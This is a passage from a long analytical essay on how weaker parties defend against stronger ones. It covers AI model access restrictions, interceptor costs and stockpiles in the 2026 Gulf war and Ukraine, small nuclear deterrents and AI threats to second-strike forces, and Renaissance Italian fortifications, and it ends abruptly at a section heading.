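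Early access is a form of third-party protection, because the supplier decides who gets it and can lose the right to provide it. In 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic chose its June partners largely by how many people depend on them, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people, but it gives low priority to owners whose systems nobody else uses. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. In the meantime, small owners can use public models, which already find many flaws. Customers of a code-scanning service that Anthropic sells to businesses used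 Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in the service's first three weeks.

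## Air defense in Ukraine and the Gulf: the price of each interception

Unlike a software patch, which protects every user at once and never runs out, an air-defense missile stops at most one incoming weapon and is then used up. The Gulf monarchies had spent decades and a great deal of oil money on such missiles by the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran then fired at its Arab neighbors as well as at Israel. Ukraine, a much poorer country, has faced Russian missiles and drones since 2022.

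### The vest and the bullet

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker paid for it. It often looks bad for the defender. *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites news reports of the US Navy firing a $2 million missile at a $2,000 drone, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. In the Gulf, aircraft shot down some Iranian drones with air-to-air missiles that cost about $1 million each, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*. Estimates of such a drone's cost range from $25,000, from the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), to $70,000, from Cicurel (2026) in *The Eroding Shield*. That makes the ratio between 15 and 41 to 1, or twice as much if the pilot needs two shots.

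These ratios leave out the damage the drone would have done. Cicurel cites a Pentagon assessment that one strike on the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain did about $200 million of damage. If a drone has a 10% chance of doing that much damage, stopping it is worth $20 million, the price of 19 of the air-to-air missiles. A cheaper weapon may also be riskier. CSIS describes an American destroyer that used its gun against a cruise missile. This saved money but let the missile come within a mile of the $2 billion ship.

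In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, the economist Schelling (1967) considers a $100 vest that stops a five-cent bullet. People who value their lives will buy the vest even though it costs 2,000 times as much as the bullet. Schelling thinks the ratio is useful instead for deciding whether the attacker should buy the bullet. The attacker wastes five cents if vests are cheap, but if they are expensive, the bullet is a very good investment even when it hurts nobody, because it makes the defender spend money on vests.

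Schelling argues that a state should weigh its own costs against the enemy's when those costs take resources away from another part of the same conflict. An oil state may be able to spend a billion dollars of its savings without weakening its defenses at all, but every interceptor it fires leaves it with one fewer for the next attack. Similarly, if an attacking government pays for its drones by letting its people go without heating, and doesn't care, the expense doesn't weaken its forces.

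There is also no natural way to compare two countries' costs. JINSA (2025), an American institute that favors close military ties with Israel, expressed the costs of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran as multiples of each country's GDP per person. Schelling saw no reason why a comparison based on national income should be the right one. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, adds that judging missile defense by relative cost assumes the attacker knows the true ratio. That is a fair objection to rejecting missile defense on the ratio alone. But if the attacker can keep firing for years, an unfavorable ratio can wear the defender down whether or not the attacker knows it.

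### What Iran fired and what got through

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) publishes a running total of the weapons its air defenses have "dealt with", but this doesn't show how many they stopped. On March 29 the total stood at 414 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,914 drones, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026). Earlier in March, Bahrain said it had intercepted at least 106 missiles and 177 drones, Middle East Eye reported. Cicurel of JINSA estimates that Iran had fired roughly 1,000 ballistic missiles and over 3,000 drones at the Gulf states by late March.

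Later official totals are less informative. In June the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the six monarchies' joint organization, said its members had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). Kossaify's *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations* (2026) reports that in November the same official told the UN that Iran had fired over 7,000. These two round numbers are too imprecise to give an interception rate, and the Gulf governments have an interest in claiming a high one.

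Cicurel puts the interception rate above 90% for the whole region, including Israel. By late March, Iran had fired about 3,770 drones and 1,560 ballistic missiles at all its targets, scoring more than 180 hits with drones and more than 90 with ballistic missiles. Drones scored twice as many hits because Iran fired more than twice as many of them. About 5% of the drones and 6% of the missiles hit something, so these totals don't support Cicurel's claim that drones are harder to stop.

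The attacker's price per hit is more useful than the cost-exchange ratio. At Cicurel's prices, Iran spent between $1.0 million and $1.5 million on drones for each one that hit its target. If every drone would have hit its target without air defense, then air defense made a hit about 20 times more expensive. But $1.5 million is still very little to pay for a hit on a valuable target. Iran damaged an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion.

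High interception rates also did little to protect trade. Of 26 known missiles and drones fired at ships in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, 14 hit. Shipping through the strait, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, effectively stopped, so the Gulf states could lose much of their export income even if they defended most of their buildings.

Anadolu's *Cost asymmetry in Gulf air defense exposes long-term sustainability risks* estimated that two days of air defense cost the Gulf states and Jordan more than $3 billion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2026) put the whole coalition's costs for the first four days at roughly $20 billion, including lost radars and aircraft. These costs were a strain, but the Gulf states ran short of interceptors long before money.

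### How fast the stocks fell

Most of these states rely on the American Patriot against ballistic missiles. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also have THAAD, which intercepts them at higher altitudes. Hvylya summarizes an estimate by the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, who started from the 165 ballistic missiles that the UAE reported in the first two days. At an average of 2.5 interceptors per missile, the defenders would have fired about 410. If American units in the country fired half of those, the UAE used about 200 of its own, or between 20% and 40% of its stock.

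Cicurel estimates that by late March Bahrain had used 87% of its Patriot interceptors, the UAE and Kuwait about 75%, and Qatar about 40%. Saudi Arabia had used only about 10% of its interceptors of all kinds. Cicurel warns that these figures depend on guesses about prewar stocks and the American share of the interceptions, but the UAE figure is consistent with Hoffmann's method. The 414 missiles reported by March 29 would have taken about 520 Emirati interceptors, between half and all of the stock that Hoffmann's percentages imply.

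The United States, which supplies Patriot interceptors, also ran low on them. At the end of July, Korte (2026) reported a CSIS estimate that the country had between 759 and 827 left, about a third of its prewar stock. By late August it had used about 1,500, according to AP's *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says*.

Replacing used interceptors takes years, and CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* concludes that time, rather than money, is now the problem. It puts production of the latest Patriot at about 650 a year, with half going to the United States and the rest to 17 other countries. Patriots in the US Army's latest budget request won't start to arrive until May 2029. Production of THAAD interceptors is 96 a year, and Saudi Arabia is still waiting for part of an order it placed in 2017.

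### A date that money can't move

Suppose a state has 800 interceptors and fires 2.5 at each ballistic missile. If the attacker builds and fires 10 missiles a day, the state uses 25 interceptors a day and runs out after 32 days. In general, the stock lasts this many days:

S / (k × m − r)

Here S is the stock of interceptors, k is the number fired at each missile, m is the number of missiles the attacker fires per day, and r is the number of new interceptors that arrive per day. The defender's money can only affect r, which is limited by factory output. The table assumes that one state could buy every new Patriot interceptor in the world, both at today's production rate of 650 a year and at the 2,000 a year that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, plans to reach by 2030.

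| Missiles the attacker fires per day | Days until the stock runs out, with no deliveries | With all of today's production | With all of the planned production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 249 | never |
| 5 | 64 | 75 | 114 |
| 10 | 32 | 34 | 41 |
| 20 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

If the attacker fires 10 missiles a day, a defender with an unlimited budget and a monopoly on the world's supply of interceptors would run out about two days later than it otherwise would. In a long war, that date depends on how fast the attacker produces missiles, but in a short war the attacker's stockpile matters more because it can fire missiles faster than it builds them.

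A defender can make its interceptors last longer by letting some weapons through. Israel did this in March, when it stopped shooting at some of the small bombs that Iranian cluster warheads release. The share of ballistic missiles that hit populated areas rose from 3% in the first two weeks to about 27% between March 13 and 22, which Cicurel attributes largely to those warheads. A defender can also buy many more interceptors before the war, while there is time to build them. Wealth helps in that case, but the defender has to guess years in advance how many missiles the attacker will have.

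### What limited the damage

The Gulf states did not run out of interceptors in the spring, mainly because Iran fired much less after the first few days. Iran launched over 430 ballistic missiles at all its targets on the first day and fewer than 30 a day in the second week. At 2.5 interceptors per missile, the first day's rate would have used up the prewar American stock of about 2,300 Patriot interceptors in a little over two days. Cicurel credits American and Israeli attacks on Iran's launchers for the decline, though Iran may also have been saving missiles. CSIS judged in April that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible course of this war, because launches had fallen so much, and that the danger was running short in the next war.

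So allied help probably did more to protect the Gulf states than their own interceptor stocks, which might have run out within weeks at the original rate of fire. The United States had also moved extra Patriot and THAAD batteries into the region before the war. But the Gulf states were relying on a third party that had other uses for its missiles. Middle East Eye reported in early March that Washington was "stonewalling" Gulf requests for more interceptors. Later that month Washington approved over $16 billion in emergency arms sales to the UAE, Kuwait and Jordan, without a clear delivery date. According to CSIS, the United States appears to have rearranged THAAD deliveries to put its own needs ahead of its allies'.

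Diplomacy also helped for a while, as a ceasefire stopped the main campaign after 39 days. But on May 4 the UAE reported that Iran had fired 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and four drones at it, injuring three people, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026). Fighting between Iran and the United States resumed in the summer, though Iran fired at a lower rate than before the ceasefire, as CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* notes. The Gulf Cooperation Council said in June that its members had chosen restraint, which may have kept the war from growing but did not end the attacks on them.

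American bases in the Gulf drew fire. Iran hit at least 17 US bases and installations across the region in the first month. In November it attacked an American air base in Kuwait and US facilities in Bahrain, and said it was responding to American surveillance flights and an attack on its communications towers (PBS News, *Iran widens Gulf attacks by targeting U.S. air base in Kuwait*, 2026). On November 18, Gulf countries reported intercepting missiles and drones from Iran and its Houthi allies in Yemen after an American strike on an Iranian island (Alashray, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*, 2026). The Gulf states had little control over these American actions.

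It is less clear whether the Gulf states would have been safer without American bases. Iran also wanted to raise the price of oil and push Gulf governments to seek an end to the war, and that required attacking oil facilities rather than bases. Drone attacks on Saudi Arabia rose from about six a day in the first ten days of the war to about 29 a day in the following week, mostly against oil fields and export facilities. A Gulf state without American troops would have given Iran one less reason to attack, but it would also have had fewer interceptors, and Iran would still have had a reason to attack its oil facilities.

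### Ukraine's cheaper defense

Ukraine has never had enough Patriot interceptors to use them freely. It has received more than 600 over the whole war with Russia, according to CSIS. Its defense ministry estimated that the United States and its partners fired 800 in the first three days of the war with Iran. The ministry wants more Patriots, so it has a reason to stress how freely others use them, but The Economist's *$6m fireworks* finds the estimate plausible.

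Because air defense missiles were scarce, Ukraine turned to guns, jamming and cheap interceptor drones, which destroy other drones by crashing into them. Suppose an interceptor drone costs $5,000 and hits half the time. Stopping one attacking drone then takes two interceptors on average, or $10,000, against a drone that cost the attacker perhaps $50,000. The cost-exchange ratio falls to 0.2, meaning the defender spends a fifth as much as the attacker. The defender can also order thousands of interceptors without waiting three years.

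Rich states now want Ukraine's drone defenses. Ukraine has sent 228 specialists to five Middle Eastern countries to help against Iranian drones, and Gulf states have tried to buy its Sting interceptors. The United States has sent the region 10,000 Merops interceptor drones, which have already worked in Ukraine. Iran fired about 3,770 drones in the first month, so 10,000 interceptors would have allowed more than two and a half attempts at each. Ukrainian manufacturers and the US military both have reasons to praise these weapons, but foreign demand is at least some evidence that they work.

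They can't stop ballistic missiles, which are far too fast for them. In August Ukraine was urgently seeking Patriots to counter nightly Russian ballistic missile attacks, while the war with Iran had drained American and Gulf arsenals and some European countries were holding on to their own Patriots, according to Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026). NATO countries pay for some of Ukraine's Patriots, but that does not give Ukraine priority, and the much richer Gulf states are waiting in the same queue.

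### Could a defender cover the whole sky?

To stop an attack of any size, a defense would have to never run out and be able to handle everything the attacker sends at once. Lasers nearly meet the first condition, because they need electricity instead of missiles. The second is harder, because a laser normally has to hold its beam on one target at a time. Suppose a laser reaches 5 kilometers and needs five seconds per drone, and the drones fly at 50 meters per second. Each drone is in range for 100 seconds, so the laser can stop at most 20 that arrive together.

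An attacker who can send 40 drones at once can choose the site, so every site worth defending needs two lasers. Forty drones cost between $2 million and $3 million at Cicurel's prices. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, a border becomes impossible to break because only so many troops can fight at one point. Drones over a refinery don't seem to face a comparable limit, at least in the numbers sent so far. Microwave weapons can disable several drones at once, which would raise the number a site could stop, but they work only at short range.

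Combat is a better test than a demonstration, and there is little sign that directed energy mattered in the first phase of the war with Iran. CSIS lists guided rockets, interceptor drones and rapid-fire guns as the cheap ways of stopping drones that American development programs have produced. The defenders also used helicopters, fighter aircraft and air-to-air missiles. The list may be incomplete, but the defenders would have had good reason to use a laser in March if one could reliably protect an oil terminal.

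Swarms of interceptor drones look more promising, although each drone that crashes into its target has to be replaced. Factories can build them in large numbers, so a small rich state could probably stock more of them than a larger but poorer enemy has attack drones. A much richer enemy could still outbuild it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, already says that the United States has "flipped the cost curve" in drone warfare. According to an analysis from West Point's Modern War Institute, this is true of drones, but the same logic should not be applied to every threat, because some defended targets are too valuable to risk even one failed interception.

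CSIS sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles. Cicurel proposes that the United States build interceptors jointly with its Middle Eastern partners. A factory at home would let a Gulf state use its wealth to build interceptors without waiting for Washington to fill its own orders first. The state would still have to build about two and a half interceptors for every missile its enemy builds.

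## Small nuclear arsenals against great powers

A Gulf state that relies on air defense has to keep up with its enemy's missile production. A nuclear-armed state can instead threaten to destroy its enemy's cities if it is attacked. It then needs enough weapons to do damage that would outweigh the gain from conquering it. Even a poor state may be able to afford that many, however rich its enemy is.

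### A loss larger than the prize

France adopted this idea in the 1960s as "deterrence of the strong by the weak". *French Nuclear Forces* (Hyland, 1985) explains that a weak state can deter a strong one if it can do the strong state more damage than the conquest is worth. President Charles de Gaulle argued in 1964 that France didn't need as many megatons as the superpowers, because a country can die only once.

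The same reasoning still guides French policy. In *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, the French Ministry of Armed Forces rejects parity with other nuclear powers and threatens damage far greater than anything an aggressor could gain. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron (2026) said that one French submarine carries as much explosive power as all the bombs that fell on Europe in the Second World War.

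The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz generalized the argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), writing that a deterrent force may offer no defense at all but can punish an attacker enough to more than cancel the gains. Missiles aimed at cities also still work after the enemy builds better ones, because they don't have to fight the enemy's missiles. Battleships, by contrast, fight each other, which is why the British battleship Dreadnought made older ones obsolete in 1906. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes a later text in which Waltz concludes that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one".

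The table shows how unequal the arsenals were in January 2026. All figures are estimates by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Those for the United States are taken from The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, and the rest from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

| State | Warheads in the military stockpile | Share of the world's stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | 45% |
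| United States | about 3,700 | 38% |
| France | about 290 | 3% |
| North Korea | about 60 | 0.6% |

If nuclear war worked like the ratio form of the contest success function, North Korea would have less than a 2% chance of winning against the United States at m = 1. By Waltz's argument, this comparison doesn't matter as long as some of North Korea's 60 warheads could reach American or allied cities.

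History is weak evidence for the argument. The United States has not invaded North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006, but it didn't invade in the half century before that either. North Korea already had an alliance with China and artillery within range of Seoul.

### How many weapons survive

Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with weapons that survive a nuclear attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, pointed out in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that one old bomb could destroy many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground, so even a large force might not deter an attack.

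Suppose an attacker destroys each weapon with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of n weapons survives is p^n.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | None of 20 survives | None of 100 survives | Weapons needed for an even chance that one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

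A larger arsenal makes the defender much safer, but a more skillful attacker can offset that gain. Each time the attacker's failure rate falls to a tenth of its previous level, the defender needs about ten times as many weapons to stay as safe.

One strike can destroy all the weapons kept in the same place, so the number of hiding places matters more than the number of warheads. France has four missile submarines and always keeps at least one at sea. The French Ministry of Armed Forces says that extra submarines can sail at short notice, which would help in a crisis but not in a surprise attack. If an attacker has a 20% chance of sinking each submarine at sea, it has a 20% chance of sinking them all when one is at sea, 4% when there are two and 0.8% when there are three. These figures assume that each submarine's chance of survival is independent, but an attacker that has found a reliable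 way to follow one can probably follow the others too.

France's early nuclear force would probably have failed this test. In 1959 the air force's chief of staff estimated that attacking the Soviet Union alone would take at least 316 bombers. France deployed 36, and *Unfit for purpose*, a history of the program, calculates that they couldn't reach Moscow even with refueling in flight. It dates a credible French deterrent to 1974 at the earliest, when a third submarine allowed France to keep one at sea at all times. The Soviet Union didn't attack France before then, but France was also an ally of the United States.

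A small arsenal may deter an attack even if each weapon has only a small chance of surviving it. Suppose conquest is worth 100 to the attacker and a single weapon landing on one of its cities means a loss of 10,000. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 20 weapons, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives, and the expected loss is at least 1,800. The attack becomes worthwhile only when the chance of any retaliation falls below 1%, which requires a 99.95% chance of destroying each weapon. This is roughly the view of the "optimists" described in NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters.

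The calculation assumes that the attacker is safe if it does nothing. A government that expects a nuclear attack within hours might accept an 18% risk to prevent something worse. A government could face that choice during a conventional war, and Lieber and Press (2016) expect the United States to fight more of these wars against nuclear-armed enemies.

### Better aim and fewer hiding places

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are the best-known critics of the view that nuclear arsenals can easily survive an attack. According to Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, they had been questioning the nuclear stalemate for more than ten years. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, they argue that computers have undercut the two main ways of protecting weapons, hardening and concealment.

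Hardening means putting missiles in strong underground silos. By a standard formula, the chance that a warhead destroys a silo is

1 − 0.5^((R/E)^2)

Here R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and E is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If R and E are equal, a warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the silo. If better guidance halves E, the chance rises to 94%. The defender has to halve R to cancel that improvement, which takes a silo that withstands roughly eight times the pressure.

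The attacker can also use the extra accuracy to achieve the same result with a smaller bomb. Lieber and Press argue that using nuclear weapons would therefore not always mean mass slaughter or suicide, particularly between unequal opponents such as the United States and North Korea. If they are right, a strong state may have less reason to refrain from a nuclear strike.

Better sensors have made nuclear forces harder to hide. Radar satellites, for example, can see through clouds, and drones can watch a road for hours. Even so, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary by Lieber and Press themselves, acknowledges that mobile forces are still hard to find. North Korea's are probably easier to find than Russia's, because the country is small and has few good roads.

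### Can AI find the rest?

AI could make nuclear forces harder to hide by combining faint signals from many sensors. It could also speed up research into new sensors and weapons, and pimpale emphasizes this second possibility in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an enemy's AI could reliably locate its submarines.

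The skeptics' first reason is that submarines are physically hard to detect. Seawater quickly absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies depend mainly on sound, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. French submarine missiles have a range of about 10,000 kilometers, which gives the submarines an enormous area to hide in. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 20 million square kilometers of ocean and a sensor can detect it from 10 kilometers away. Covering the whole area would take at least 64,000 sensors. If AI doubled the detection range, 16,000 would be enough, but someone would still have to build, place and maintain them while the submarine's owner tried to disable them.

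The attacker also has to keep track of whatever it finds. An hour after the attacker loses contact, a submarine moving at 20 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometers. A truck carrying a missile can drive 20 kilometers in the half hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. The truck can also hide in a tunnel or travel among decoys. AI can help the defender as well, for example by planning movements around satellite passes.

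A disarming strike must also succeed at several tasks at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which takes the danger seriously, lists three: stopping the victim from launching on warning, destroying all its submarines within minutes of each other, and destroying its mobile launchers. An attacker with a 95% chance of success at each task would still fail overall 14% of the time. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead might make such a strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

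An attacker might prefer to block the launch order. The researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. But a summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, describes cyberattacks on command networks as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Even a delay could give the attacker time to find the remaining launchers and submarines.

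Cyberattacks on nuclear networks are more worrying than the search for submarines, because AI has a record of finding software flaws, while there is little public evidence of a breakthrough in finding submarines. However, an attacker can't test a cyberattack on a real nuclear network without risking a war, so even if a model does well on simulated networks, its owner would be unsure whether the attack would work on the real one. Some states also have backup systems for retaliating even if their leaders are dead or cut off.

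### A shield for the survivors

If a first strike destroys most of a small arsenal, the attacker's missile defenses only have to stop the few weapons that are left. Suppose the strike destroys 95% of 20 weapons on average and the defenses stop 90% of the rest. Each weapon then has a 0.5% chance of reaching its target, and the chance that none does is 90%, compared with 36% without the defenses. Waltz allowed for this in 1981 by making an exception for a breakthrough in missile defense.

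AI could improve such defenses by telling real warheads from decoys. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so ten identical-looking objects may require ten times as many interceptors as one. But the defender has to identify the warheads correctly on the first day of a nuclear war, among decoys it may never have seen before. The weaker state can also change how it delivers its weapons. North Korea is developing missiles that maneuver to evade defenses, and Waltz suggested that trucks or small boats could deliver bombs.

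Macron ordered more warheads for France in March 2026, citing improvements in its rivals' defenses as one reason. This was the first increase since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. Macron denied that France was joining an arms race and said it still didn't need an arsenal as large as its rivals'. But it does need one that can get through their defenses, which becomes harder as those defenses improve.

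### Small attacks and the will to respond

Britain had possessed nuclear weapons for three decades when Argentina, which had none, seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. Britain retook them with ships and soldiers. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied Indian positions in the mountains near Kargil, in Kashmir. India fought back with conventional forces, and American pressure helped end the conflict. Nuclear weapons didn't prevent that war, but they may have kept it small, since India avoided crossing the line that divides Kashmir.

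Attackers have even struck nuclear forces without provoking nuclear retaliation. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda believe have nuclear missions. Ukrainian drones damaged several of the roughly 67 Russian bombers that can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Both attacks left most of the victim's nuclear force intact, so the victim would still have risked losing everything by using it.

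In 1959 Francis Perrin, a head of France's atomic energy commission, warned de Gaulle that nuclear weapons would be useless in minor wars and that using them against the Soviet Union in a major war would amount to national suicide. Waltz answers that a state defending its own territory usually cares more about it than an attacker who wants to annex it, and the attacker knows this. This argument is convincing when the attacker wants the whole country, but much less so when it wants only a remote island or a strip of border.

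De Gaulle seems to have shared some of these doubts in private. In 1963 he described the French force as a "starter" that would pull the United States into a war. If so, a French strike might have mattered mainly by making American help harder to withhold.

A patient rival could take an owner's wealth in steps too small to be worth a nuclear war. If it took 2% of the owner's remaining wealth every year, the owner would have only 36% left after 50 years. Relative wealth therefore matters again in conflicts below the nuclear threshold. This is why Macron wants conventional forces, including early warning, air defense and long-range missiles, alongside the nuclear ones.

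### Ukraine's inherited warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had together. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to send them to Russia. In the Budapest Memorandum of that December, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They did not promise to fight for Ukraine if someone broke the agreement. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022.

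It is disputed whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and the Soviet Union had built the long-range missiles to hit the United States rather than nearby targets. Warheads need regular maintenance, and Ukraine had no factory for them. Many warheads also need fresh supplies of tritium, a radioactive gas, because half of it decays every 12 years.

But Ukraine had skilled engineers and physical custody of the weapons, and its factories had built some of the missiles. It also had bombers and cruise missiles better suited to nearby targets. With enough time, its engineers might have bypassed the locks or used the nuclear material in new warheads.

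Ukraine might not have had that time. Its economy was collapsing, and both Washington and Moscow were pressing it to disarm. Waltz notes that a nuclear power may be tempted to destroy a hostile country's force while it is still small, so trying to take control of the warheads could have provoked the war it was meant to prevent. Ukraine also received nuclear fuel and financial help for giving them up. Keeping the warheads might eventually have made Ukraine safer, but the years before they became usable would have been very dangerous.

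### Owners who need someone else's bomb

A private owner can't realistically build a nuclear deterrent. States control the materials, and any government would try to stop a company building bombs long before it had 20 of them hidden. Private owners, like countries without nuclear weapons, therefore depend on a state for this protection.

Macron's new policy gives Europe's non-nuclear states a larger part in French deterrence. They can join exercises and may host French nuclear-capable aircraft during a crisis. Spreading the aircraft across Europe also helps France by making them harder to destroy, as IFRI notes. But only the French president can order the use of French nuclear weapons, and Macron said France was not offering a guarantee in the strict sense. An ally that relies on France has to hope that a future president will consider its survival vital to France.

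### When the rival pulls ahead

An attacker who cares about expected gains and losses has reason to leave a nuclear-armed owner alone if

s × w × L > V

Here s is the chance that some weapons survive and reach their targets, w is the chance that the owner uses them, L is the damage they do, and V is the value of the conquest.

This formula is surprisingly kind to an owner who grows slowly. Take the consuming owner from the opening example after 50 years. If the rival's wealth stays equally concentrated in its cities, each weapon can destroy 117 times as much wealth as at the start, but the prize has grown only 2.7 times. The owner could then be equally safe with s × w at about a fortieth of its original value. (This assumes that the attacker wants the owner's wealth. The value of a harbor or a buffer zone may grow along with the attacker.)

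But a rival with a growing capability share can reduce s much faster than that. If its chance of destroying each of 20 weapons rises from 95% to 99.99%, the chance that any survive falls from 64% to 0.2%. The owner would need about 10,000 weapons to get back to 64%. Moving the existing weapons to better hiding places would probably be cheaper, if the owner knows which of the old hiding places no longer work.

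A state with much better AI could develop a new way of finding submarines and keep it secret from their owner, just as AI companies can learn of a weakness in an encryption key before the key's owner does. The owner's protection depends on the attacker's estimate of s. A new sensor can lower that estimate even if it wouldn't work in a war, and both sides could then suffer a nuclear war that the attacker had wrongly expected to avoid.

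Nuclear states already behave as if their arsenals protect them less over time. All nine are modernizing, and Kristensen and Korda think the most important reason may be the need to preserve a second strike as rivals improve their weapons and defenses. NTI (2025) reports concern that fast commercial innovation could undermine plans to replace Cold War weapons with newer versions of the same kind. France can be secure with a fifteenth as many warheads as Russia, but not if it falls far behind in technology for hiding submarines. Its next submarine, *L'Invincible*, is due to sail in 2036 and will have to stay hidden from sensors that don't exist yet.

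## The Italian city-states after 1494

The city-states of Renaissance Italy were rich but, unlike nuclear states, could not threaten a great power with ruin. They relied on walls, hired soldiers and allies. France invaded in 1494, beginning the Italian Wars, and fought Spain and the Holy Roman Empire over the peninsula until 1559. Pessina (2022), in *L’organizzazione militare della repubblica di Siena, 1524-1555*, counts only Venice and the Papal States as really independent by the end, with Genoa and Florence partly so. Yet attack had become harder during those years, because engineers had learned to build fortifications that could better withstand siege guns.

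### Rich cities and hired armies

Venice minted more gold coins than England and France combined, according to CCCOnline's *The Great City-States of the Renaissance*. Milan was rich too, though much less so. *Public Banks and State Finance in Florence and Venice* (Pezzolo, 2018) describes how Florence's merchant bankers could raise huge sums and move them across the continent. Most of these states kept few soldiers in peacetime and hired professional captains and their companies when war came. Siena, the smallest of the four, had a permanent company to guard its main square and a part-time militia.

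France could spend far more than any of the Italian city-states, but the gap varied widely. The table uses the scudo and the ducat, gold coins of similar value, and converts French livres at a little over two to the scudo.

| State | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Siena, all spending by its main treasury in 1529, the highest known | 70,700 scudi |
| Venice, revenue in the early fifteenth century | 800,000 to 1.1 million ducats |
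| France, spending on war alone during the Italian Wars | 3 to 12 million livres, or about 1.3 to 5.5 million scudi |

So France spent 20 to 80 times as much on war as Siena spent on everything, while Venice was at least comparable to France. All these figures are rough. The Venetian ones come from a memorandum that uses round numbers and names a duke of Milan who took power decades after its supposed date of 1423. Pessina warns that Siena's books leave out many expenses. But even if Siena spent twice what its books show, France would still have spent at least nine times more.

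The same memorandum credits Florence with 4,000 horsemen and Siena with 2,000. Charles VIII of France crossed the Alps with about 25,000 men, 8,000 of them Swiss mercenaries. Together, the Italians could match him. In July 1495 a league that included Venice and Milan met the returning French at Fornovo with about 20,000 men against 10,000. The French fought their way through and got home, but they soon lost everything they had conquered.

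### From siege guns to bastions

Charles VIII's bronze guns were light enough for horses to pull as fast as the army marched, and he reached Naples within six months. The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini's account made these guns famous, but later writers may have relied on it too much, since Florence and other cities let the French in without a siege.

Old walls were vulnerable to cannon because they were high, to keep out men with ladders, and fairly thin. Siena's were 6 to 10 meters high and only 1 to 1.5 meters thick, with towers that couldn't hold heavy guns. The new fortresses had low, thick ramparts, often of earth, which offered a smaller target and absorbed cannonballs. Their corners had bastions, pointed platforms that stuck out from the wall. Guns on the side of one bastion could fire along the face of the next, which left attackers no blind spot at the foot of the wall.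 Pepper's *Sword and Spade* describes the outworks that engineers often added in front.

An army couldn't safely march past a well-garrisoned fortress of this kind, because the garrison could attack the army's supplies. To take it, the army had to surround it, often for a year or more, with siege works beyond the range of the defenders' guns. It also had to guard those works against a relief army, as the University of Oregon's *Was there a Military Revolution in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century* explains. Siena's walls were 7 kilometers long. If they formed a circle, besiegers 1 kilometer away had to hold a ring about 13 kilometers long. Even an army of 30,000 would have only about 2,300 men per kilometer, and the defenders could choose where to break out.

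The historian Geoffrey Parker made these fortresses central to his account of a "military revolution", in which better guns, bastions and larger armies changed European states. In *Technological Innovation and Search for Consensus*, Rabà finds that the long struggle between France and the Habsburgs in Italy supports Parker's thesis. Scholars dispute whether the change helped small states, and Siena is the standard example.

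### What Siena spent on its walls

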